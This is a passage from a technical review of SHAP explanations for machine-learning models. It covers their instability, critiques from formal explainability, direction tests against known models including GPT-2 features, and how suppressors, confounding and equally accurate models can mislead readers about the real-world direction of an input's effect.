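Even with all these choices fixed, KernelSHAP can give different results from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by rerunning KernelSHAP with new random seeds on the same trained model and examples. The seeds controlled KernelSHAP's own sampling and the random choice of 100 training examples (50 for the smallest data set) as background data.

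One study tested six types of model on 45,960 census records about income, 988 German credit applications and 392 diabetes records. A neural network predicted with high confidence that one German applicant was a bad risk. Two explanations of that prediction had no top-three inputs in common: one ranked savings, employment history and credit duration highest, while the other ranked checking account status, existing credit lines and credit history highest.

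The sizes of the SHAP values changed much less than their order. Hwang and colleagues measured the change in size as the straight-line distance between two sets of SHAP values, which was often close to zero. To measure the change in order, they compared the lists of the top three inputs using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all inputs on either list that are not on both. If two lists share two of their three inputs, then two of the four different inputs are not shared and the distance is 0.5, even if the inputs competing for third place were nearly tied. The Jaccard distances often approached those from a random benchmark, which shuffled rankings around a common order.

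Much of this disagreement arises because some inputs are almost equally important. In the German credit data, one input stood out and the next few had almost the same importance, so a little noise was enough to reorder those few. In the income data, the SHAP values of the top inputs varied noticeably. SHAP's sampling noise caused more disagreement than retraining the model did in the income data, but less in the two smaller data sets.

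SHAP values fluctuated less for confident predictions, those with probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1. But the values were also smaller, so their order still changed.

Hwang and colleagues did not count sign changes, but a linear model gives an idea of how common they might be. With $K$ randomly drawn background examples, the sample mean of an input typically misses the true mean by $1/\sqrt K$ standard deviations. For a normally distributed input, the share of people whose SHAP value then gets the wrong sign is, on average,

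$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

This is 4.5% with 50 background examples, 3.2% with 100 and 1.0% with 1,000. Nearly all of these people are close to the mean, so their SHAP values are small.

Sampling noise does not change the direction of a linear model's SHAP curve if the analyst uses the same background sample for every point, because the error shifts all the points equally. If each point has its own sample, the errors differ and can make a rising curve appear to dip.

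*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compared how reliably several explanation methods rank the inputs of random forests and support vector machines. SHAP's rankings were generally more stable than those of LIME or of DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals. This agrees with earlier comparisons of SHAP and LIME. However, a stable ranking can still give the wrong impression of the direction of an input's effect.

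### Nearby counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of an example that gets a different decision from the model, such as the same loan applicant with a slightly higher income. *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) examines how much SHAP values shift between an example and its nearest counterfactuals. It describes SHAP explanations as fragile because small, realistic changes to an example can shift its SHAP values a lot.

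For each example, the study runs DiCE with several random seeds, pools the resulting counterfactuals, removes duplicates and keeps the nearest ones. It then computes SHAP values in log-odds and records how far each input's value has moved. It uses the same background data throughout to keep differences between samples from being mistaken for fragility. The study covers four data sets common in fairness research, with logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model. It also compares stability between groups of people and identifies the inputs that shift most often.

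A large shift in SHAP values can be correct. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so when an input changes, the shift in its SHAP value is exactly the effect of that change, even if the SHAP value crosses zero. For any model, completeness requires the shifts to add up to the change in the prediction, so if a small change to an example changes the prediction a lot, the SHAP values have to change too.

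If an input's SHAP value changes when the input itself does not, the model contains interactions. In the rent model with the suburban baseline, a central flat of 50 square metres has a SHAP value of 240 for area. Moving the flat to the suburbs reduces this to 200. Its area is the same, so the drop is not a response to area.

### Does a large SHAP value mean an important input?

Readers commonly use the absolute size of a SHAP value to judge how much an input matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, argue that this can fail even without sampling noise. One of their examples is a regression tree with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

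| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and the example to explain is (1, 1). The average output is 0.75 with no input known, 1 if only $x_1$ is known and 1.25 if only $x_2$ is known. The prediction is 1. The SHAP values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

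$x_2$ receives all of the attribution for this prediction, even though changing $x_2$ would leave the prediction at 1 and changing $x_1$ would raise it to 1.5.

Létoffé and colleagues judge importance by a standard from formal explainability, which uses logic to prove facts about a model. A set of inputs guarantees a prediction if holding those inputs at their values keeps the output the same, within some tolerance, whatever values the other inputs take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if it contains no unnecessary inputs. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

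Here, $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ alone is an abductive explanation. $x_2=1$ alone is not enough, because the output could be 1 or 1.5. So $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not, the opposite of what one would infer from their SHAP values. This conclusion requires a tolerance below 0.5, but the paper sets it at exactly 0.5. Under its definition, 1 and 1.5 would then count as the same output.

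*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism beyond trees with abrupt jumps to continuous and smooth models. Even in a linear model, an important input has a SHAP value of zero when it equals its background mean.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that such values could lead people to overlook important inputs or spend time on irrelevant ones, and concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that the counterexamples are small and artificial by arguing that there are enough of them to show a general problem. However, their number does not show how often the problem affects models in use. Mindful Modeler reports that, in practice, SHAP, importance rankings and effect curves have usually given a coherent picture of a model, but describes this evidence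 as anecdotal.

The main reply to the criticism is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. SHAP divides the gap between the prediction and the average, which is 0.25 in the tree example, among the inputs. Learning that $x_1=1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 if $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is known to be 1, so $x_1$'s average contribution is zero. Relevance concerns which inputs are enough to fix the output, and it has no degrees. With zero tolerance, an input that can change a credit score by 0.001 points is just as relevant as one that can change it by 100.

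This reply defends the calculation but not the common habit of treating inputs with small SHAP values as unimportant. The critics have partly moved towards this position. Létoffé and colleagues now blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula, and *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) also keeps Shapley values but redefines the scores. They still object to SHAP in its usual form. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) says that SHAP's lack of rigour can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions.

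One way to build their standard into the Shapley formula is to set $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the tree example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, as the critics think they should. But fixing one more input can never undo a guarantee, so these values are never negative. They can show that an input matters, but not whether increasing it would raise or lower the output.

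## Tests of direction against what trained models do

Many benchmarks for explanation methods check whether SHAP finds the inputs that matter, but not whether it shows which way those inputs push the output. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) defines a "faithfulness" score as the correlation between the attributions and the absolute change in output from replacing each input. Suppose three inputs change a prediction by −5, +1 and +3. Under the formula as printed, attributions of exactly −5, +1 and +3 score −0.72, while 5, 1 and 3 score a perfect 1. The benchmark's "monotonicity" score, which is unrelated to monotone models, checks whether adding the inputs in turn changes the output by amounts whose sizes follow the attributions' ranking.

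A test of direction needs an independent standard for whether each input raises or lowers the output. Researchers have used common knowledge about house prices, changes made inside a language model, networks with hand-set weights and the equations of a physical system.

### House prices

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, trained a random forest on house sales in King County, Washington, and tested it on sales from December 2023. Half of its predictions were within about 10.6% of the actual price. They also trained models to predict an electrical property of polymers and whether a compound inhibits HIV, but they tested direction only on the house-price model.

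For two houses, they divided the difference in an input's SHAP values by the difference in the input itself:

$$\frac{\phi_i(x^{(1)})-\phi_i(x^{(2)})}{x_i^{(1)}-x_i^{(2)}}.$$

The expected result was positive for living area and building grade, and negative for traffic noise. When both houses had the same value of an input, the expected difference in attribution was zero.

The researchers compared seven existing ways of handling absent inputs with their own method, pairwise Shapley values. This is baseline Shapley with another real house as the baseline, chosen either at random or for its similarity to the house being explained. They divided its attribution by the difference between the two houses. The pairwise method matched the expected direction more often than any other method for all three inputs.

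The results for living area, in dollars per square foot, suggest why. The table shows most of the methods. The figures for the existing methods are based on 500 random pairs of houses.

| How the method fills in absent inputs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 95 | 250 |
| Values drawn evenly from each input's range | 170 | 264 |
| Marginal SHAP | 172 | 239 |
| Marginal SHAP with 10 summary examples | 260 | 270 |
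| Conditional SHAP | 234 | 244 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 158 | 235 |
| Pairwise, random house | 191 | 135 |
| Pairwise, comparable house | 189 | 139 |

All the means are positive, so every method gets the direction right on average. But the values vary much more under the existing methods. If the values were normally distributed, about 24% would be negative for marginal SHAP and 9% for the pairwise method with a comparable house. The actual distributions are skewed, so these are only rough estimates of how often the sign was wrong.

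A negative value does not show that SHAP misrepresented the model's response, because the two houses may also differ in every other input. In the earlier rent model, for example, area had a SHAP value of 240 for the central flat of 50 square metres and 220 for the suburban flat of 52. The calculation gives (240 − 220)/(50 − 52) = −10 per square metre, although the predicted rent rises with area everywhere. The pairwise method uses the suburban flat as the baseline for the central one. This gives area an attribution of −24, or +12 per square metre, which has the right sign.

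The pairwise method is a form of baseline Shapley, so it never gives the wrong sign for a model that is increasing in the input. It also automatically passes the test for houses with equal values of the input, because an input that equals the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero. The other methods often fail that test, conditional SHAP most of all. The scoring therefore favoured the pairwise method, which Xu and colleagues proposed.

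They also judged explanations against an expectation about prices rather than a measurement of the model. They did not constrain the forest to be monotone, so it may have learned that extra space lowers the price of some houses. An explanation that correctly showed this would have counted as an error.

A second experiment tested the SHAP curve more directly. The researchers took 500 houses and changed only the living area, in steps of 50 square feet up to 250 in either direction. They compared the change in predicted price with the change in the SHAP value for area. The distributions of these two changes differed for marginal SHAP, as expected in a model with interactions. They differed more for conditional SHAP, which spread the price change over several inputs.

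When the two houses differed only in area, the pairwise method's attribution to area was identical to the finite difference, because by completeness area must get the whole difference in price. The method generally matched the expected direction better as the reference house became more similar, perhaps because fewer differences between the houses mean fewer interactions that can affect the result.

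### Features inside GPT-2

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP values with the effects of making changes inside a model. Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any one time. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and it was right 76% of the time.

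They computed SHAP values for the probe on 2,000 sentences, with 100 others as background data, and averaged the signed values for each feature. Then they took 116 features that were active reasonably often, increased each one inside GPT-2, and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows rank correlations across the 116 features.

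| Score for each feature | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects but none of the direction of those effects. The probe's weights gave some indication of direction but none of size. Both of the larger correlations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores as SHAP because the probe is linear.

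SHAP fails on direction because of the averaging. The sign of an average SHAP value depends on the gap between the feature's mean in the explained sentences and its mean in the background data, and that gap is largely random. A feature that is active in 5% of sentences appears in only about five of the 100 background sentences, so chance affects the gap considerably. The weight avoids this problem because it is the probe's slope.

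The size of the gap is less arbitrary, because the gap tends to be larger for features whose activity varies more. That may also have helped SHAP in the test of size, because Xie and Al-Moubayed made larger changes to features that were normally more active. Such features could therefore have both larger SHAP values and larger measured effects.

SHAP values for single sentences matched the direction of a feature's effect better than values averaged over the whole data set. For 100 sentences, the researchers set individual features to zero and correlated the effects with the attributions. Among features that were active in the sentence, the average correlation with direction was 0.144 for single-sentence values and −0.311 for the data-set averages. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the correlations were 0.094 and −0.438. Single-sentence values had the higher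 correlation in 88% of sentences with the linear probe and 92% with the neural network.

The linear formula may explain this. Most features are usually inactive, so their background means are low and an active feature is normally above its mean. Its SHAP value then has the same sign as its weight. The strongly negative correlations for the averages are harder to interpret, because all 100 sentences share the same set of averages. If a few important features had the wrong sign by chance, the correlation would be lower in many sentences at once.

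Even the better correlations are weak, but the experiment could not have produced perfect ones. The SHAP values explain the probe, while the measured effects come from GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. The measure of sentiment was also imperfect. Deleting a sentiment word from a sentence moved the preference for "wonderful" in the expected direction in 77% of cases, and adding a short clause with such a word did so in 70%.

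The main contrast between SHAP and the weights was fairly stable. In a repeat with ten random selections of 20 features, the average correlation with direction was −0.02 for SHAP and 0.32 for the weights. However, none of the individual tests in that repeat remained significant after correction.

Another kind of average keeps the direction. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) applies SHAP to a neural network that predicts how small-scale weather moves quantities up and down in the atmosphere. Before averaging, it multiplies each SHAP value by the sign of the input's deviation from its mean, a step it takes from earlier work. In a linear model this gives

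$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(x_i-\mu_i)\,\phi_i\bigr]=\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}\,|x_i-\mu_i|,$$

which always has the sign of the slope. For the four applicants whose SHAP values for income were −40, −20, +20 and +40, reversing the sign for the two below the mean gives an average of +30 instead of zero, which is the slope of 2 times the average distance of 15.

For the linear sentiment probe, this calculation would have given every feature the same sign as its weight if deviations were measured from the background mean. Like other single-number summaries, it can still miss U-shaped effects and a minority of cases that respond in the opposite direction.

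### Images with known rules

In the two studies above, nobody knew exactly what rule the model had learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AttributionLab* by setting a neural network's weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, counts the pixels of each colour, and outputs the most common colour. A red pixel therefore raises the score for "red" and lowers the scores for the other colours.

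They argue that designing the data is not enough, because a trained network may solve the task in a way its designers did not intend. In one example, a network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image, although the designers meant it to use those in the centre too.

Zhang and colleagues then tested DeepSHAP, the fast approximation for neural networks. They scored it with F1, which is high only if a method highlights most of the relevant pixels and few others, and set a pass mark of 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored the signs but failed when they scored only the positive pixels or only the negative ones. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

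This failure must come from DeepSHAP's layer-by-layer approximation or its settings, such as the comparison images or the separate treatment of colour channels, rather than from the Shapley formula itself. Exact Shapley values would get every sign right if the baseline were a plain background image and each pixel were treated as one input, because adding a red pixel always raises the score for "red".

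In a geoscience study, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) got more favourable results on a similar task. They trained a network on 450,000 images to decide whether circular or square frames covered more area, and it was right more than 99% of the time. Compared with a blank image, pixels in a circular frame should count towards "circles" and against "squares".

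DeepSHAP distinguished the two kinds of frame by sign, but with a lot of noise. In the examples shown, its attributions correlated with the expected ones at about 0.5 to 0.6. The best method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. LRP passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Another version of LRP gave every frame the same sign, whichever class the frame supported.

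The two studies differ partly in how strictly they judge the sign. A frame can be mostly positive and still contain many negative pixels, which is acceptable for judging what a shape contributes but not what one pixel does. The frame study also assumes that the trained network uses all of each frame, the kind of assumption Zhang and colleagues question. If the network relied mainly on corners or edges, some of the apparent noise would accurately describe how the network works. Mamalakis and colleagues used a large number of training images to reduce this risk.

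Mamalakis and colleagues also checked whether a change of units, such as from kelvin to degrees Celsius, affects the explanation. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. DeepSHAP gave similar explanations before and after the shift because it compares each input with background data that shift in the same way. Several other methods assigned zero attribution to the body of every frame because those pixels now had a value of zero.

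### Known physical equations

Many scientific models predict a quantity instead of a class, and a known equation can be used to test their attributions. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) presents a framework for generating artificial regression data in which the true attribution can be derived for every sample. The output is a sum of functions that each take one input. This is the easiest case for SHAP because the inputs don't interact.

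Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 equations, a harder system that does contain interactions. These equations describe a highly simplified form of convection with three variables and are a standard example of chaos. They trained a network to predict the three values a short time ahead, which it did with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. From the equations, they could calculate the true effect of a small change in each variable on each later value.

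They built three sets of correct answers, one for each family of explanation methods. The first contains the true local slopes, for comparison with gradients. The second multiplies each slope by the input's value. The third applies the Integrated Gradients formula to the true slopes, with the mean state as the baseline. They also used the third set for SHAP, though it is not an exact reference for that method. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave similar results here.

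| Comparison | Reference for the same family | Reference for another family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signs that agree | 90–100% | 65–76% |
| Correlation between sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

These ranges describe families of methods rather than SHAP alone, and the sizes exclude one variant of LRP. The sign comparison omits the weakest quarter of the effects, where the sign is mostly numerical noise.

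Higgs and colleagues say that signs agree fairly well even across families because the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each slope. But an attribution's sign also depends on the reference value, which can account for much of the 24–35% of cases where signs disagree. An attribution can therefore be correct relative to its reference value and still have a different sign from the slope.

Because these references come from the equations, comparing explanations with them tests the network as well as the explanation method. In most comparisons with the matching reference, the explanations were least accurate in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network that has learned the wrong slopes can still predict well. Some of the disagreement may arise because the explanations correctly describe what the network learned.

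Researchers can check larger weather models against adjoint models, which calculate how a physics-based forecast responds to small changes in its starting conditions. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In one, an AI model and a physics-based model traced the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow band of moisture. In the other, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effects of moisture by a factor of about ten. Both comparisons tested gradients. Testing SHAP this way in a realistic model would require a suitable physical reference for attributions.

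### Signs, curves and averages

The results are easier to reconcile if one sorts them by what each test read from SHAP.

| What the test read | Study | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of single values | Zhang and colleagues | Hand-set rule | DeepSHAP failed on both positive and negative pixels |
| Signs of single values | Mamalakis and colleagues | Known shapes | Mostly right for whole shapes, noisy for pixels |
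| Differences between examples | Xu and colleagues | Expected effect on price | Pairwise method did best |
| Points on a SHAP curve | Xu and colleagues | Model's own response | Changes in marginal and conditional values did not match changes in price |
| Averages of signed values | Xie and Al-Moubayed | Changes inside GPT-2 | No relation to direction |

The sign of a single value has a clear meaning in the image tests, because a pixel is either present or replaced by a blank background. In their wine-quality experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues instead used attributions to infer a local slope, and the results were no better than guessing. A plain average of signed values loses the direction even for a linear probe, but the regression that Kim and colleagues used on seven data sets can recover it when the effect is roughly linear.

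The evidence on SHAP curves is the thinnest, although theory suggests that they are the most reliable of the three. None of these studies reports how often an individual curve slopes in the same direction as the model's own response. Xu and colleagues came close by testing ten altered living areas for each of 500 houses, but they compared the overall distributions of the changes instead of counting how often the signs agreed.

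## From the model's direction to the world's

SHAP can describe a model's response to an input perfectly and still give the wrong direction for the input's effect on the real outcome. Models are trained to predict accurately, and an input can improve accuracy without affecting the outcome or even being related to it.

### Suppressors

Suppose a model estimates the weight of some food from a kitchen scale's reading and the weight of the container. The reading is the sum of the two weights, so the best model is

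$$\text{food}=\text{reading}-\text{container}.$$

If heavy containers hold no more or less food than light ones, the container's weight alone can't predict the amount of food. It helps only by removing noise from the reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. In the general form given in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the first input is a signal plus a disturbance, the second is the disturbance alone, and weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly. In a classification version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), a model with only the second input does no better than chance, but a model with both inputs is always right.

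Suppose the average reading is 800 grams and the average container weighs 300 grams. The table shows marginal SHAP values for 500 grams of food in a 200-gram container, before and after two different changes.

| | Reading | Container | Predicted food | SHAP, reading | SHAP, container |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 200 | 500 | −100 | +100 |
| Raise only the container input | 700 | 300 | 400 | −100 | 0 |
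| Move the food to a heavier container | 800 | 300 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP curve for the container falls by 1 per gram, which is exactly how the model responds. It corresponds to the second row, where the reading stays the same and a heavier container implies less food. In a real kitchen, a heavier container also raises the reading, and the amount of food stays the same.

Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation between the two inputs, but if the weights are normally distributed, it only halves the error in this example. When the container's weight is added first, it contributes nothing, because it carries no information about the food. When it is added second, its contribution has a slope of −1, so the average slope is −0.5. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that attribute importance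 to suppressors.

The mistake is harder to spot when the inputs are less familiar. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, blood glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of diabetes as about $0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-109.3)$. For a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 93% after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 2% after one with 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading.

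High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values, but these don't show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. If the first patient had eaten 40 grams more carbohydrate, the glucose reading would have been 16 points higher and the probability would still have been 93%.

### Confounding

A suppressor has no association with the outcome, whereas a confounded input has one that comes at least partly from a common cause of the input and the outcome. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that relies on a confounded input can fail when the association changes, while using a suppressor often improves predictions.

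Attributions may not show which of the two an input is. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. The networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals. Yet five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, strongly highlighted the watermark even in networks trained with no watermarks, or with watermarks equally common for both animals. The study used absolute values, so it did not test direction.

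SHAP's documentation includes a warning about confounding, illustrated with a simulated business problem. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues generated data on 10,000 customers and trained a boosted tree model on eight inputs to predict who would renew a subscription. They knew the true effects because they had written the simulation.

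| Input | Direction in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Customers who need the product less get larger discounts |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product more report more bugs |
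| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but larger | Another input, customer interactions, takes part of the credit |
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | None: this input is independent of the others |

The first three inputs are also the three most important according to SHAP. A manager who acted on the plot would cut discounts, spend more on advertising and perhaps treat bugs as beneficial. The model is still useful for forecasting revenue, because customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew.

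A hidden cause can easily outweigh an input's own effect. If the outcome is $\beta x+\gamma u$ and the model cannot see $u$, the best linear model based on $x$ has the slope

$$\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,u)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}.$$

In the simulation's code, a discount that is 10 percentage points larger adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal. But customers with such a discount also have a product need that is about 0.66 lower, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1, and this lowers the log-odds by about 0.83. The effect of this hidden cause is therefore more than 20 times as large as the discount's own effect, before the model's other inputs account for any of it.

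Statistical adjustment can help if the analyst has measured the common causes. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which trains one model to predict the input from the possible common causes and another to predict the outcome from them. The method then tests whether the unexplained part of the input predicts the unexplained part of the outcome. For advertising spending, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, it still estimated a large negative effect because the data did not include product need.

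Adjusting for the wrong inputs can hide effects. Sales calls lead to customer interactions, which also make renewal more likely, so adjusting for interactions removes part of a call's effect. Dropping interactions from the model brought the SHAP curve closer to the true effect. The analyst therefore has to know which inputs are causes and which are consequences, which SHAP cannot show. For hidden causes like product need, Dillon and colleagues recommend experiments, or natural sources of randomness such as a discount that starts at a sharp cut-off.

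### How often researchers make this step

Three-quarters of the 181 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed used SHAP or LIME to draw conclusions about the direction of inputs' effects, and nearly all (97.8%) drew conclusions about their strength. In 42.5% of the papers, researchers treated the explanations as facts about the data rather than about the model. The share was only 16.1% among papers in leading business journals.

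The researchers classified the papers by hand, compared their labels with those from a language model, and rechecked the disagreements. A paper counted only if it described the real outcome, drew recommendations from the explanations, and never limited its interpretation to the model. It did not have to claim causation; saying that an input "is associated with" higher customer turnover was enough. Some of these statements may well be true, as the one about bug reports and renewals is. So 42.5% is the share of papers whose conclusions, true or not, went beyond what the explanations could support.

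### Direction in 81 simulated data sets

To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 examples each, with a yes-or-no outcome. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 30), the number of squared terms and of interactions (0, 5 or 10 of each), and the correlation between one pair of inputs (0, 0.5 or 1). For each data set they searched several families of models and kept the best one.

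Their direction score compares the SHAP curve with the true formula $g$. They took 100 test examples and shifted one input at a time by one, two and three standard deviations in each direction, with the others fixed. For example $k$, input $i$ and shift $\delta$, let $\Delta\phi$ be the change in the SHAP value and $\Delta g$ the change in the output of the true formula. The shift counts as correct if $A_{ki}(\delta)=1$, where

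$$A_{ki}(\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\Delta g|>\varepsilon_1 \text{ and } \Delta\phi\,\Delta g>0,\\ 1 & \text{if } |\Delta g|\le\varepsilon_1 \text{ and } |\Delta\phi|<\varepsilon_2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line applies to shifts that hardly change the true output, where the SHAP value should hardly change either. The direction score of an input is the average of $A_{ki}(\delta)$ over all examples and shifts, so a score of 0.9 means SHAP was right in 90% of these cases. For each data set, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of the five most important inputs.

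SHAP's direction scores were high on average and better than LIME's, but they were much lower for a tail of data sets. LIME's worst scores were about 0.5, close to guessing. SHAP had a longer tail on the rank correlation between its importance ranking and the true one, which fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. Using 2,000 background examples instead of 500 made no significant difference, so a small background sample probably doesn't explain the poor results.

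A low direction score can occur because the model learned the wrong response or because the SHAP curve misrepresents a model that learned the right one, which can happen when inputs interact. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, but comparing the model's output with the true formula after each shift would.

The model's accuracy matters, however. For each data set, Wang and colleagues trained three models in each of four accuracy ranges between 70% and 90%. SHAP's direction score rose by an average of 0.104 with each step of 5 percentage points, or about 0.31 from the lowest range to the highest. SHAP still scored poorly on some accurate models.

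Stronger correlation, more squared terms and more interactions all went with worse results. Wang and colleagues identify correlation as the main problem among the data's properties. Only one pair of inputs was correlated in each data set, so averaging over five inputs may understate how much correlation affects that pair. In a third of the data sets, the two inputs were exact copies of each other. If their true linear effects are +0.8 and −0.3, the data show only the sum of +0.5, so no method can discover that the second effect is negative.

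In other respects the test favoured SHAP. The formula for the outcome used only inputs that the model was given, so there were no hidden causes like product need. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often SHAP gets the direction of causal effects right in ordinary business data.

### Equally good models with different directions

A model's accuracy is not enough to show the direction of an input's effect in the world, because many different models can predict about equally well on the same data. These models form the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Such models can arise when one input is an exact copy of another, but a strong correlation between inputs is enough.

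Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of $r$, and the true slopes of a linear outcome are +0.2 and +0.8. Moving an amount $t$ from the first slope to the second raises the mean squared error by

$$t^2\operatorname{Var}(x_1-x_2)=2t^2(1-r).$$

With $r=0.98$ and $t=0.5$, the slopes become −0.3 and +1.3, but the error rises by only 0.01. If the outcome contains noise with a variance of 1, this is a 1% increase, which a test set of ordinary size might not detect. Marginal SHAP would correctly show that the output rises with $x_1$ in the first model and falls in the second, but only one of these directions is right for the outcome.

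For each of 81 data sets, Wang and colleagues collected ten models with accuracies within 3 percentage points of each other. In one data set with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies the stricter case of models that agree on their predictions but have different SHAP values, and attributes the difference to the type of model.

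Wang and colleagues then asked whether users could identify bad explanations by checking how much the ten models agreed. They measured agreement on explanations as the average rank correlation between the models' SHAP importance rankings, and agreement on predictions as the share of examples for which two models gave the same answer.

| Type of agreement | Correlation with SHAP's direction score | Correlation with SHAP's ranking score |
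|---|---|---|
| Importance rankings | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |

Agreement on rankings was a good indicator that the ranking was right. It accounted for about 63% of the variation in the ranking score but only 11% in the direction score, no more than agreement on predictions did. This is unsurprising because the rankings use mean absolute SHAP values, which leave out the sign.

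Comparing the signs of an input's attributions across models would give a better warning about direction. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) reports an input's attribution as positive or negative only if every good model gives it the same sign. But even when all the models agree, the sign may show only that the input's value is above or below average. To check direction, one would compare the slopes of the SHAP curves across models, or how each model's output changes when the input is raised.

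Averaging the models' SHAP values may not help. Wang and colleagues' results for direction conflict. Their main text reports an improvement, but their appendix reports that the average score fell significantly.

Checking whether models agree also cannot reveal confounding or suppression. Every accurate model of the kitchen scale subtracts the container's weight, and good models of the subscription data would probably all associate discounts with lost customers. Agreement shows that one pattern fits the data best, but that pattern may not be causal.

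### Rankings that change with correlation

Two other studies from 2026 concern the size of attributions rather than their direction. In June, Cickovic and Serafino described a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They generated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a linear combination of the inputs plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network, and ranked the inputs with SHAP and three other methods. They repeated this 500 times.

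When the inputs were independent, the rankings nearly matched the order of the true coefficients. When the inputs were correlated, the median rank correlation with the true order was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. The correlations between inputs were mostly mild, with a median size of about 0.20. Inputs among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

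Some of this disagreement may come from the standard of comparison. Mean absolute SHAP values depend on how much an input varies as well as on its coefficient, so the two rankings can differ even for a perfect model if the inputs have different spreads. Cickovic and Serafino, who did not test signs, recommend reporting the importance of groups of related inputs and testing how the output changes when the inputs change.

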